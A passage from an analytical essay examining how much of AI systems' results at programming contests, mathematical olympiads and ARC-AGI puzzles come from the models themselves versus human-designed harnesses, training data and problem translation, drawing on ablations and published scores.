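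The system with "no bespoke harness" still had a harness, because someone had connected two models to a code runner and given one of them the final choice. But nothing in that arrangement was specific to the ICPC, and much the same one would work for most programming tasks. Clever guessing is also unlikely to explain the record on first submissions, since a strategy for using 50 submissions is of little use to a system that needs only one. However, the experimental model may have rejected many programs before that first submission.

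The AtCoder World Tour Finals, held in Japan in July 2026, were harder. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists five problems worth 8,300 points in total and an exhibition match against an OpenAI agent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the agent solved all five problems, and the best human scored 4,300. The agent took about three hours to solve one problem and longer to solve another, and it made several failed attempts at both.

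OpenAI also won the heuristic division, where programs compete for the best score on an open-ended task. A year earlier, it had come second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organizers picked a task meant to favor humans, and that Dębiak guessed people would need at least a few more days to match the AI's score. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* based the final ranking on new test inputs, so nobody could win by fitting a program to the provisional tests.

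Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, told viewers of the algorithm contest's livestream that the system was a model with a small harness that used more computing power on each problem. That could mean anything from letting the model think longer to drawing thousands of attempts, as AlphaCode did. Even a small harness can contain a lot of task-specific content, as a one-line hint would in the cipher contest. Nothing Minaiev said suggests such a hint, but OpenAI has not published this harness in the way it published o1-ioi's strategy.

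The same goes for the company's IOI result in 2025. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI disclosed neither its method nor how much compute it used. So the evidence that these wins needed little contest-specific engineering comes mainly from OpenAI's employees. It fits the o3 results, and I see no strong reason to doubt it, but outsiders cannot check it.

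### NVIDIA's openly specialized systems

GenCluster, from Samadi and colleagues at NVIDIA, is openly a custom-built pipeline. It follows o1-ioi in dividing problems into subtasks, clustering programs by their results on generated tests, and submitting programs in turn, starting with the hardest subtask. Its main new feature is a tournament. The program with the longest reasoning behind it represents each cluster, and the model compares it with ten randomly chosen rivals, picking the better program each time. The system then ranks the clusters by number of wins.

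GenCluster used gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. With 5,000 programs per subtask, it scored 446.75 on the IOI 2025 problems, just above the gold threshold of 438.3. The team also tried other selection rules on the same programs. This isolates the effect of the selection rule much better than comparing o1-ioi with o3, which are different models.

| How the system chose 50 submissions per problem | Score |
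|---|---|
| Most reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| At random | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs agreed most with all the other programs | 314.22 |
| Tournament, with a random program representing each cluster | 406.49 |
| Full GenCluster strategy | 446.75 |

Here the hand-designed strategy did win the medal. The model and its programs were the same throughout, and the selection rule made a difference of almost 147 points. (The scores come from a single set of programs, so another set would have given somewhat different ones.)

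Choosing the answers with the most reasoning had worked for o3 but did worse than chance for gpt-oss-120b. AlphaCode's rule of starting with the largest clusters did no better than chance for gpt-oss-120b, probably because the model solved the hardest subtasks so rarely that its largest clusters were common mistakes. So a strategy that works for one model and set of problems can be useless for another, and we can't assign a fixed share of the credit to "clustering" or "longest reasoning."

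The tournament also complicates the idea that humans supplied the winning judgment, because people came up with the tournament but the model decided every match. Asking a model to compare two answers is a general technique, and nobody at NVIDIA told gpt-oss-120b which algorithm a problem needed. OpenAI's lightly scaffolded entry scored 533.29 on the same problems with a stronger model, so the strategy made up for only part of the difference between the two models.

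NVIDIA's next strategy, GenCorrect, gave more of the planning to the model. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes five rounds for each problem. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the system submits ten chosen to differ as much as possible. It then shows the model some of the programs with their scores on each subtask and asks for better ones. The five rounds use up the 50 submissions. The model sees the whole problem and chooses which subtask to work on, but it is still prompted to aim for the largest remaining gap in the score.

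Some of the hand-written rules look suboptimal. For example, when GenCorrect selects programs, it scores them higher for signs of completeness, including a main function, even though its IOI prompt instructs the model not to write one.

The five rounds still helped a lot. Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, a large model that the team had trained for programming contests, averaged 343.9 on the IOI 2025 problems after one round and 502.0 after five. A much smaller model, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, went from 360.6 to 468.2. The larger model gained more, apparently because it learned better from its failures. Human contestants also see their scores and try again, so this feedback gives the system no information that they lack.

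### How much the last round of bespoke work added

For IOI 2026, the team adapted GenCorrect to the contest, using the previous year's problems for practice. They trained the large model on solutions from a stronger "teacher" model. They compressed it to run 3.7 times as fast, although this lowered its single-attempt score. In the fifth round, it wrote 1,000 programs instead of 200, and a new procedure tested and ranked them to choose the last ten submissions.

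This version ran during the contest in August, before the problems became public, with the same time limits and no internet access. It scored 535.4 out of 600. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) gives the top human score as 498.27, by Xu Qiwen of China. NVIDIA's run was unofficial and the organizers didn't supervise it. It also used up to 760 high-end processors at once, which none of the contestants in Tashkent had.

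After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran the standard GenCorrect pipeline five times on the same problems. It averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The competition version scored 13.68 points above that average, but at least one of the standard runs beat it.

The general pipeline's scores ranged from about 27 points below its average to 24 above, which gives a rough limit on how much the last adaptations were worth. If the competition version varies as much, its live score could have been that far above or below its true average, which would then be between about 511 and 562. The adaptations would have added at most about 40 points, and they might have lowered the score by 10. These limits are loose because they rest on five runs of the general pipeline and only one of the competition version. But the adaptations could not have added more than 79 points, because the general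 pipeline's average was already that close to a perfect score.

Even the general pipeline beat the top human by an average of 23 points, so the special fifth round was probably not needed for the win, although the general pipeline's lowest score was just below Xu's. Both versions are called "Ultra-CC" in the results, so it isn't clear whether the new teacher is part of the difference. The later runs were not live either, and the compression was meant for a timed contest.

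Ficek and colleagues also use "general" in a narrow sense, to mean a pipeline that they did not adapt specifically to IOI 2026. It doesn't meet the definition of a general-purpose harness, because its prompts, submission budget and feedback are all designed for programming contests. The comparison therefore limits how much the adaptations to IOI 2026 could have contributed, but it doesn't measure the effect of the other contest-specific work, which both versions included.

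### Twenty-two thousand practice problems

The largest of those layers is in the model. NVIDIA collected 22,000 problems from programming sites and 16 families of contests over the past two decades. Other AI models, called teachers, wrote worked solutions, and NVIDIA trained its own models on them. Training on 1.2 million solutions raised the small model's average single-attempt score at IOI 2025 from 130 to 280, and reinforcement learning raised it to 291. The larger model started higher and gained less. Its score rose from 273 to 304 with the first teacher and to about 356, before compression, with the stronger teacher used for IOI 2026.

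People wrote the problems, the tests and many reference solutions. This is a human contribution, but it is different from writing a strategy. A scaffold's designer decides what the system will do at a certain step, while someone who supplies training problems leaves the model to work out which technique fits a new one. If we removed GenCorrect's five rounds, Ultra-CC would still have the skill it gained from practice, so an ablation of the scaffold would credit that skill to the model.

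Human contestants also prepare by working through old contests, and nobody credits their medals to their coaches. The IOI 2026 problems were also new to the model, because they were not public when it ran, but they were of a kind that NVIDIA knew very well. Chollet had this in mind when he wrote that training data can produce skill, and Ficek and colleagues themselves warn that their findings may not hold outside competitive programming. The small model's training did carry over to the ICPC, where its success rate on a single attempt rose from 16.9% to 51.0%, but the ICPC closely resembles the IOI.

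The same question applies to systems whose makers did no special training for a contest. OpenAI's statement that it trained no model "specifically for the ICPC" does not specify how many old contest problems its general models had trained on. Its developers had contests in mind when they built o3, since they used Codeforces problems to check its progress during training. All the systems with published training details, from AlphaCode in 2022 to Ultra-CC in 2026, trained on contest problems, even as OpenAI's selection strategies became simpler. Measuring how much this training contributes would require training a strong model from the start without any contest problems, which is far more expensive than measuring a reranker's contribution by switching it off.

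## Who did the work in the olympiad mathematics systems?

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for high school students. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained its language model from scratch without any contest problems, using 100 million theorems and proofs that a computer had generated from random diagrams. But people wrote the rules of geometry that the rest of the system uses, and later work suggests that those rules can solve many of the problems without the language model.

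### The engine and the language model

AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine has a fixed list of if-then rules. It applies every rule to every fact it has, adds the results to its facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. An algebra component does the same for equations between angles, ratios and distances.

Many olympiad proofs depend on a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. The engine can't add one, because its rules only apply to points already in the diagram, and there are infinitely many places to put a new one. When the engine gets stuck, the language model suggests a construction, and the engine starts again with it added to the diagram. This repeats until the engine finds a proof or the attempts run out.

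Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem from ancient Greece. If two sides of a triangle are equal, AB = AC, then the angles at B and C are equal.

1. The engine starts from AB = AC and fails to reach the conclusion.
2. The language model suggests a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine now has BD = DC. Triangles ABD and ACD also share the side AD, so all three pairs of sides match, and the angles at B and C must be equal.
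4. Since D lies on BC, these are also the angles of the original triangle, which completes the proof.

The language model contributed only one line, but it was the only step that took any imagination. Whether the proof needs that step depends on the engine's rules. The Greek mathematician Pappus proved the same theorem without an extra point, by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. An engine that could use his argument wouldn't have needed D. So the number of problems that need the language model depends partly on how good an engine people have built.

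### Twenty-five problems out of thirty

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO problems set since 2000. It solved 25, while an average gold medalist would have solved about 26. They also ran its deduction engine with other sources of new points, and with none.

| System | Problems solved (out of 30) |
|---|---|
| Deductive rules only | 7 |
| Full engine (rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Full engine, with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
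| Full engine, with human-designed heuristics suggesting points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine alone solved 14 problems, and half of those depended on the algebra that DeepMind's engineers had added. Adding the language model solved another 11, while adding human heuristics instead solved another 4. The heuristics were fixed templates such as "if OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, extend AO beyond O by its own length." From these figures, the language model seemed to have learned something about where to put points that experts had failed to write down.

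The figures for the older methods were too low. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues retested an algebraic technique that the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, and reported the results in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024). The technique gives each point coordinates, turns the problem into polynomial equations and works out whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it, although their software couldn't express four of the others. They solved 21 by running it alongside AlphaGeometry's engine and stopping as soon as either succeeded. This took a laptop and no neural network, with a limit of five minutes per problem. Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed.

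In theory, Wu's method can settle all 30 problems, and it fails only when it runs out of time or memory. As with the cipher pipeline, a person found the method beforehand, in this case decades before the test. One clear advantage of AlphaGeometry is that people can read its proofs.

### Random points do as well

The result that most weakens the case for crediting the language model comes from *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, in which Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) replaced the model with random choice. Their program added random points to the diagram and ran a symbolic engine, repeating this up to 4,096 times per problem. It solved 25 of the 30 problems. They also found that one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs assumes without justification that three points lie on a line, which reduces AlphaGeometry's score to 24.

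Their full system, HAGeo, solved 28, again with no neural network. It measures the diagram to find points with some special property, such as a place where three lines happen to cross or a midpoint that lies on a circle. The method comes from human insight about geometry, but it applies to almost any diagram, and nobody chose it for a particular problem.

AlphaGeometry's language model may still have been useful, because Duan and colleagues had also built a better engine. It ran about 20 times as fast as the original and could handle one point under two names, which helps in hard proofs. With no added points, it solved 15 problems, only one more than the original, but its speed made it practical to test thousands of guesses. To isolate the language model's contribution, someone would have to give it and the random method the same engine and number of attempts.

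Still, it's hard to argue that solving those 25 problems required a learned sense of where to put points. The original heuristics had solved only 18, but that now looks like a weakness of those particular templates. An ablation that replaces a model with a human method can exaggerate the model's contribution if the human method is poor.

Duan and colleagues also collected 409 olympiad problems that people had rated for difficulty. With roughly equal numbers of attempts, trying random points solved 204 of these, AlphaGeometry 177 and HAGeo 263. AlphaGeometry had to run with a much narrower search than usual to fit on the same machine. On the 71 problems of upper-middle difficulty, AlphaGeometry and random points each solved 13, while HAGeo solved 29. So at that level, a good human idea about which points to try worked better than either AlphaGeometry or random points.

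### What AlphaGeometry2 changed

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, improved both the system's deduction engine and its language model. They extended the language for describing problems to include moving points and more kinds of equation, which raised its coverage of the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 from 66% to 88%. They made the engine more than 300 times as fast and enabled it to handle one point under two names. They based the new language models on Gemini, trained them on about 300 million generated theorems, and gave them the facts the engine had already derived. They also ran several searches at once and made the facts proved in each available to the others.

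AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of 50 problems, compared with 27 for the original AlphaGeometry and about 41 for an average gold medalist. Its new engine could solve 16 of the 42 alone, and the other 26 needed extra points added to the diagram. The system solved 2 of those 26 when the language models gave only their most likely suggestion and 9 when they gave 32 varied suggestions. The rest required the full search. The models' suggestions were good enough to guide a search, but their top suggestion was seldom right, and the system relied on a fast engine to reject the bad ones.

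### Does translation give away part of the solution?

A person had to translate each problem into AlphaGeometry's special language before the system could start. Chalmers and his coauthors criticized this kind of preparation in the 1990s, and sometimes it really does help.

The original Problem 6 from 2008, for example, describes a four-sided figure and says that a certain circle touches all four of its sides when they are extended. AlphaGeometry's language required the translator to construct points one at a time, so the translated version starts with the circle, places four points on it, draws the tangent line at each, and uses the points where the tangents cross as the figure's corners. The engine therefore begins with the circle's center and the four points of contact, none of which the original names. The language model is supposed to supply such extra points, so the translator gave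 the system a hint. It was probably a small one, because these five points are among the first that a trained student would draw.

The same issue came up at the 2024 IMO, when Google DeepMind combined AlphaGeometry2 with a new system, AlphaProof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain that AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It learned by trying to prove or disprove about 80 million Lean statements, which another model had translated from about a million problems written in ordinary language. For the contest, human experts translated the five problems that AlphaGeometry2 didn't handle.

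Four of those five ask contestants to find an answer and then prove it. Problem 1, for instance, asks for all real numbers α with the following property: for every positive whole number n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n. (The brackets mean "round down to a whole number.") The answer is the even integers. Lean needs a definite statement to prove, and a translator who wrote "show that these are exactly the even integers" would have done the first half of the problem.

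The experts left the answer blank instead. A general model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, proposed 500 answers to each problem, and AlphaProof tried to eliminate the wrong ones. Some wrong answers are easy to disprove. For example, the answer "all integers" to Problem 1 fails at α = 1 and n = 2, because 1 + 2 = 3 is not a multiple of 2. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, spending at most ten minutes on each.

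AlphaProof disproved only 7% of the proposed answers to Problem 6, which asks for the smallest valid upper limit. To show that a proposed limit is too high, AlphaProof would have to prove that a lower one works, which is most of the original problem. Filtering therefore helped much less on this problem, but the correct answer still came from a model and not from the translators.

AlphaProof proved Problems 1, 2 and 6, and AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Only five human contestants solved Problem 6. But AlphaProof spent two to three days on each problem it solved, while contestants get four and a half hours for three problems. It used that time for *test-time training*, which means adjusting a model's weights on the task it is being tested on. It trained on hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, which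 Gemini and other software had generated.

Hubert and colleagues also tried their automatic translator on the contest problems. It succeeded on Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved. The human translators therefore probably made little difference to the score, although they removed the risk of a bad translation. Automatic translation was less reliable in general. Their translator got 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems right on the first try, and Gemini correctly translated 33 of 44 geometry problems for AlphaGeometry2.

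### Proofs in ordinary language

A year later, the human translators, the special language and the list of geometry rules were no longer needed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 IMO, Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. According to Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, both systems read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and both earned full marks on five of the six problems.

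Humans still did some of the preparation. The forum post *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes Google's statement that it gave Gemini a selected collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added "general hints and tips on how to approach IMO problems" to the model's instructions. How much such tips help depends on what they are. A tip like "check the small cases first" is useful far beyond the IMO, while "look for a quantity that never changes" often helps with olympiad problems, but neither tells the model how to solve a particular problem.

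Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, published all of their prompts, so outsiders can see exactly what they contributed. Their pipeline works like this:

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt tells it to justify every step and to admit it if it has only a partial result.
2. The model reviews its solution and tries to improve it.
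3. In a separate request, the same model acts as a grader and lists every fault, either as a critical error or as a gap in the argument.
4. The model can then check the list and remove complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the solution and sends it back to the grader.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes the grader five times in a row, and gives up on one that keeps failing.

Without tools or web search, the pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, had used a simpler method with the same models. Each model generated 32 solutions to a problem, and human graders marked the one it selected as best. Gemini scored 31.6% of the points this way, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. Huang and Yang report their result as 85.7%, though five out of six is 83.3%.

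So the scaffold made a very large difference, but its prompts contain no mathematics that would help with these problems. They give the model general instructions to write, check and correct its work. The objection's second premise, that the designers wrote the solution into the scaffold, is therefore false here, much as it was for GPT-6 Astra's memory.

In their early experiments with Gemini, Huang and Yang did some of the work themselves by telling the model to use induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2. They later removed these problem-specific hints and changed nothing else. Gemini still solved both problems, but it needed more computation because it had to do the searching that the hints had saved.

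Some of the pipeline's benefit came from giving the models more tokens (pieces of words) to reason with. Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens to reason about each request, and it nearly always used them all on the first attempt. The second step let it use up to that many again. The comparison with MathArena's scores therefore doesn't separate the effect of good checking from that of extra computing, and a model with a higher token limit might gain less from the pipeline.

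The three models began with quite different scores, but all solved the same five problems with the pipeline. They probably had most of the necessary ideas already and had been losing points for errors and gaps in their proofs, which careful checking can repair. Checking can't easily supply an idea that a model never has, and all three failed on Problem 6.

MathArena also ran the pipeline on a contest for university students held after Huang and Yang released their code. Gemini scored 94.5% with the pipeline, which would have placed it 3rd among 434 human participants, and 57.7% without it, which would have placed it 92nd. The designers couldn't have seen those problems, so this is the best evidence that the method works on new ones. However, the pipeline isn't a fully general-purpose harness, because it is a method for writing proofs and one of its prompts tells the model to act as an IMO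 grader.

### Gold and full marks in 2026

NVIDIA entered the 2026 IMO with a much larger version of the same idea. It used three versions of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, two of which Moshkov and colleagues had trained further on olympiad-style proofs. For each problem, the models wrote 384 proofs in response to eight prompts. One prompt suggested breaking the problem into smaller results, and another suggested looking for counterexamples. The models then judged every proof 16 times. If no proof got 16 perfect verdicts, the system selected at most 16 of the best, showed the models the criticisms and asked for 192 revisions. It could repeat this for up to eight rounds. Finally, the models scored the surviving proofs as an IMO grader would, and the system submitted the one with the highest average score.

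Official IMO graders gave the system 30 points, one more than it needed for gold. It got full marks on four problems, for 28 points, and one point on each of the other two. The medal therefore depended on one point of partial credit, and almost any helpful part of the pipeline could have made the difference. The eight prompts contain some human strategy, but it applies to proofs in general.

Asking more models to vote on a proof doesn't help much if they all overlook the same gap. NVIDIA's internal graders estimated the score at about 32 because they gave too much credit to the proofs of Problems 3 and 6. A separate panel of models made the same mistake when the team consulted it later.

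Other systems did better that year. ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reports that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), got full marks. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) quotes RedNote as saying that its model was graded through the contest's official process and that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention during the test. Those rules would rule out the kind of live help that Lenat gave EURISKO, but would still allow a pipeline that people wrote beforehand, including NVIDIA's elaborate system.

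The evidence for full marks with little or no scaffold is weaker. InternetUA relays a LinkedIn post by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, who gave the 2026 problems to four AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, the startup Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He reported that all four scored 42 out of 42. Das probably didn't build an olympiad pipeline of his own, since he is an investor trying out other companies' systems. But the systems may have had their own scaffolds, and InternetUA doesn't explain who graded the proofs or how many attempts each system had.

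## What do scores on ARC's static puzzles measure?

Experts have long known methods that work well on Olympiad problems, so a designer can build many of them into a pipeline. François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that such preparation would help as little as possible. Each puzzle has its own rule, and solving it takes only ideas that small children have, such as counting and the idea that objects hold together. If the design worked perfectly, a score would measure only how well a system handles something new.

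### A worked example

The first two versions of the test, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), share a format, described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). A puzzle has a few pairs of example grids, usually three, and one or more test grids. Each grid is at most 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colors. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then draw the complete output for each test grid. The solver gets two attempts, and every cell must be right.

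Here is a small made-up puzzle, with numbers for colors and dots for black.

```
          Example 1     Example 2     Test

Input     . . .         4 . .         6 . .
          2 . 3         . . .         . . 7
          . . .         . 5 .         8 . .

Output    . . .         . . .           ?
          . . .         . . .
          2 . 3         4 5 .
```

The colored cells fall to the bottom. In the test, the 7 drops into the bottom right corner and the 6 lands on top of the 8. Neither example has one cell landing on another, so the solver has to assume the cells are solid.

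ARC-AGI-2 puzzles usually combine two or more rules. For example, a colored corner might determine whether the other cells fall or rise. The puzzles are still manageable for people, since at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in the test. ARC Prize keeps 120 "semi-private" puzzles, which it uses to test commercial models over the internet, and 120 private ones for the final contest scores. The scores below are from the semi-private set unless stated otherwise.

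### Writing programs and testing them

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write possible rules for each puzzle as Python programs. Other code ran each program on the puzzle's examples and kept the ones that gave the right outputs. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he reports solving half of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with about 8,000 programs per puzzle. His method scored 43.0% on the semi-private set, where it used 2,048 programs per puzzle, according to ARC Prize.

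On the falling puzzle, a program that moves every colored cell down one row would pass the first example and fail the second, so the code would reject it. A program that moves every colored cell to the bottom row would pass both examples but get the test wrong, because the 6 and the 8 would end up in the same cell. The examples can therefore rule out most bad programs, but not all.

This is much like AlphaCode's filter. Greenblatt put more of his own knowledge into the prompts. He gave GPT-4o worked solutions with meticulous step-by-step reasoning, choosing different ones for puzzles whose grids change size. He also described the grids in text, which he found much better than showing the model only images, and asked it to revise programs after seeing their outputs. He credits these additions with a substantial improvement over generating 8,000 programs alone.

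Some readers objected that Greenblatt had studied the benchmark and thought of the strategy, while GPT-4o only did some of the labor. Greenblatt did think of the strategy, and he also supplied worked solutions and grid descriptions specific to the task. But none of this contained the rule for a hidden puzzle, so GPT-4o still had to find it.

Jeremy Berman, a software developer, added an evolutionary process. Over several rounds, his system ranked programs by how well they did on the examples, showed the best ones to the model and asked for improved versions. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Berman reported that the best score for a language model without such a system was 18%.

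For ARC-AGI-2, Berman replaced Python with English because the new rules were often too complicated to write as neat code, as he explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. His system evolved written instructions, and a second model tested them by applying them to the examples. The system scored 29.4% with Grok 4, which scored about 16% alone. The switch to English was a human discovery about the test, but it had a drawback, because a model can misapply a correct instruction, while a program runs the same way every time.

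Eric Pang kept Python and had his system save useful programs in a library for later puzzles. The library he published contains knowledge of the domain, but a model wrote its 538 programs for ARC's training puzzles, and Pang's contribution was deciding to keep them. His system scored 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2, solving about four fewer puzzles than Berman's. The run cost $476, compared with $3,648 for Berman's, according to ARC Prize's community leaderboard. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports even closer scores on ARC-AGI-1, with 77.1% for Pang and 79.6% for Berman.

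Program search does badly without a strong enough model. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes about three months of work by two people on a program-writing system for ARC-AGI-2. They fine-tuned models small enough to run on the contest's computers and scored 1.67%. So program search doesn't supply the solutions, though it can greatly improve the score of a model that is able to write them.

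### Training on a single puzzle

NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest with a different method, test-time training. Its system scored 24.03% on the private set for about 20 cents per puzzle. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, describe how the version that NVARC released handles a puzzle:

1. Code makes 128 copies of the examples by turning or mirroring the grids in eight ways and swapping the colors in 16 ways.
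2. The system trains a small set of extra weights on these copies, starting afresh for every puzzle.
3. The adapted model sees the test grid in 16 versions. For each one, the code collects every answer to which the model gives a probability above 20%.
4. The code turns these answers back to the original position and colors. The model then estimates how likely each one is in eight new versions of the puzzle.
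5. The system submits the two answers with the best combination of frequency and estimated likelihood.

The copies contain human knowledge about what ARC rules are like. If we rotate every grid in the falling puzzle by 90 degrees, the cells slide sideways, but they still follow a single rule. The puzzle also still has a single rule if we change all the 2s to 9s. NVARC's designers could rely on this because they had seen many ARC puzzles. On a task such as reading maps or handwriting, mirrored copies could teach the model something false.

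This knowledge doesn't include the rule for any particular puzzle, which the model has to get from the examples. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports a test of this on ARC-AGI-1. Training on a puzzle's own examples raised accuracy on its test grid, but the improvement vanished when the examples had wrong outputs. So the improvement came from the content of the examples and not just from extra training.

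The designers also prepared the model long before it saw a hidden puzzle. NVARC trained it on 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic. Language models wrote the synthetic puzzles in a process NVARC designed. NVIDIA says that after this training the final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns." The team cut the model's vocabulary to 16 tokens, for the ten colors and a few markers, so it can't write a sentence.

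Generating many practice puzzles doesn't guarantee that they will be useful. Nguyen and Trinh created 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules, and checked that the rules behaved differently and that simple shortcuts couldn't solve the puzzles. Training NVARC's model on them did not improve it. Training it on 1,920 records of real ARC puzzles raised the average score from 28.96% to 31.72%. The synthetic puzzles differed from real ones in many ways. For instance, their outputs were never larger than their inputs, and every input had exactly six colors. The model had also been trained on about 100,000 puzzles already, so more puzzles of a different kind may have added little.

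The real puzzles were probably more useful because they reflect the habits of the people who write ARC puzzles. A system can learn from them what sort of rule to expect, though not the specific rule of a hidden puzzle. In Chollet's terms, the individual rules are new to the developers, but they already know the kind of puzzle.

Other entrants put such knowledge into the network's structure. The ARChitects, who came second in 2025 with 16.53%, changed a language model's position tracking so that it used each token's row and column instead of its place in a line. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, got 20% on ARC-AGI-1's evaluation set. It used no training data except the puzzle it was solving, but its designers built the network to treat rotated and recolored grids alike.

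### A solver with no neural network

Nicky Case and Nora Danger describe their program AlexNot in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It has no neural network and searches for the shortest rule that accounts for a puzzle's examples. The search is guided by hand-written pattern-matchers, which are based on the basic ideas about objects that ARC assumes everyone has. AlexNot solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035.

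That is close to the 12.64% that took third place in 2025. But AlexNot was scored on public puzzles, which anyone can study, rather than private ones, so its score may be somewhat inflated. It is still good evidence that a person can write down enough of ARC's basic ideas for a program to solve some of the puzzles without any learning. The program finds each puzzle's rule by itself, as the cipher pipeline finds the shift.

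Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They take this as evidence that symbolic and neural methods work better together than alone. NVARC's released model averaged 28.96% in Nguyen and Trinh's runs, so AlexNot may have added about two and a half points. However, scores from repeated runs of the same NVARC configuration have a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so the gain could be mostly luck.

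### Reasoning models with a plain prompt

Chollet and colleagues also test commercial models with a plain prompt that doesn't mention ARC. In December 2025 Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 this way, for 81 cents per puzzle. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37.6% for $2.20, according to ARC Prize (2025). Both beat NVARC's 24.03%, but NVARC had to run offline on a small computing budget.

A scaffold could still raise scores a lot. The startup Poetiq built one that has a model propose, check and revise its answers. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per puzzle about 38-fold, to $31. ARC Prize called the scaffolds of this kind it had seen "domain-specific," though Poetiq reported a similar improvement with Opus 4.5.

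That same month, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% by itself, according to figures that IntuitionLabs collected. The new model almost matched an older one that had an elaborate scaffold. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq then put GPT-5.2 in its scaffold and reached 75%. That score is from the public set, so we can't simply subtract 52.9% to get the scaffold's contribution.

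A plain prompt doesn't guarantee that the puzzles are unfamiliar to the model. ARC Prize's prompt gave the grids as numbers without explaining which color each number stands for. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning, correctly matching 3 to its ARC color. It had almost certainly learned this from ARC material in its training data. ARC Prize concluded that models were overfitting to the two tests, meaning they did better on ARC than on equally new problems of other kinds. It couldn't tell whether the companies had done this on purpose or how much it helped. Knowing the colors doesn't reveal a puzzle's hidden rule, but a model with this much exposure to ARC has had some of the same preparation as NVARC's.

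Similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 can therefore mean very different things. Pang's system got 26.0%, NVARC's 24.03%, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model from 2026, got 22.8% at its lowest reasoning setting. NVARC's model can only produce colored grids, and Pang's system works only on tasks with examples that a program can reproduce. Qwen, the only one of the three not designed around ARC, can also write an essay or fix a program, and its score rises to 42.4% if it reasons for longer.

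### The 2026 results

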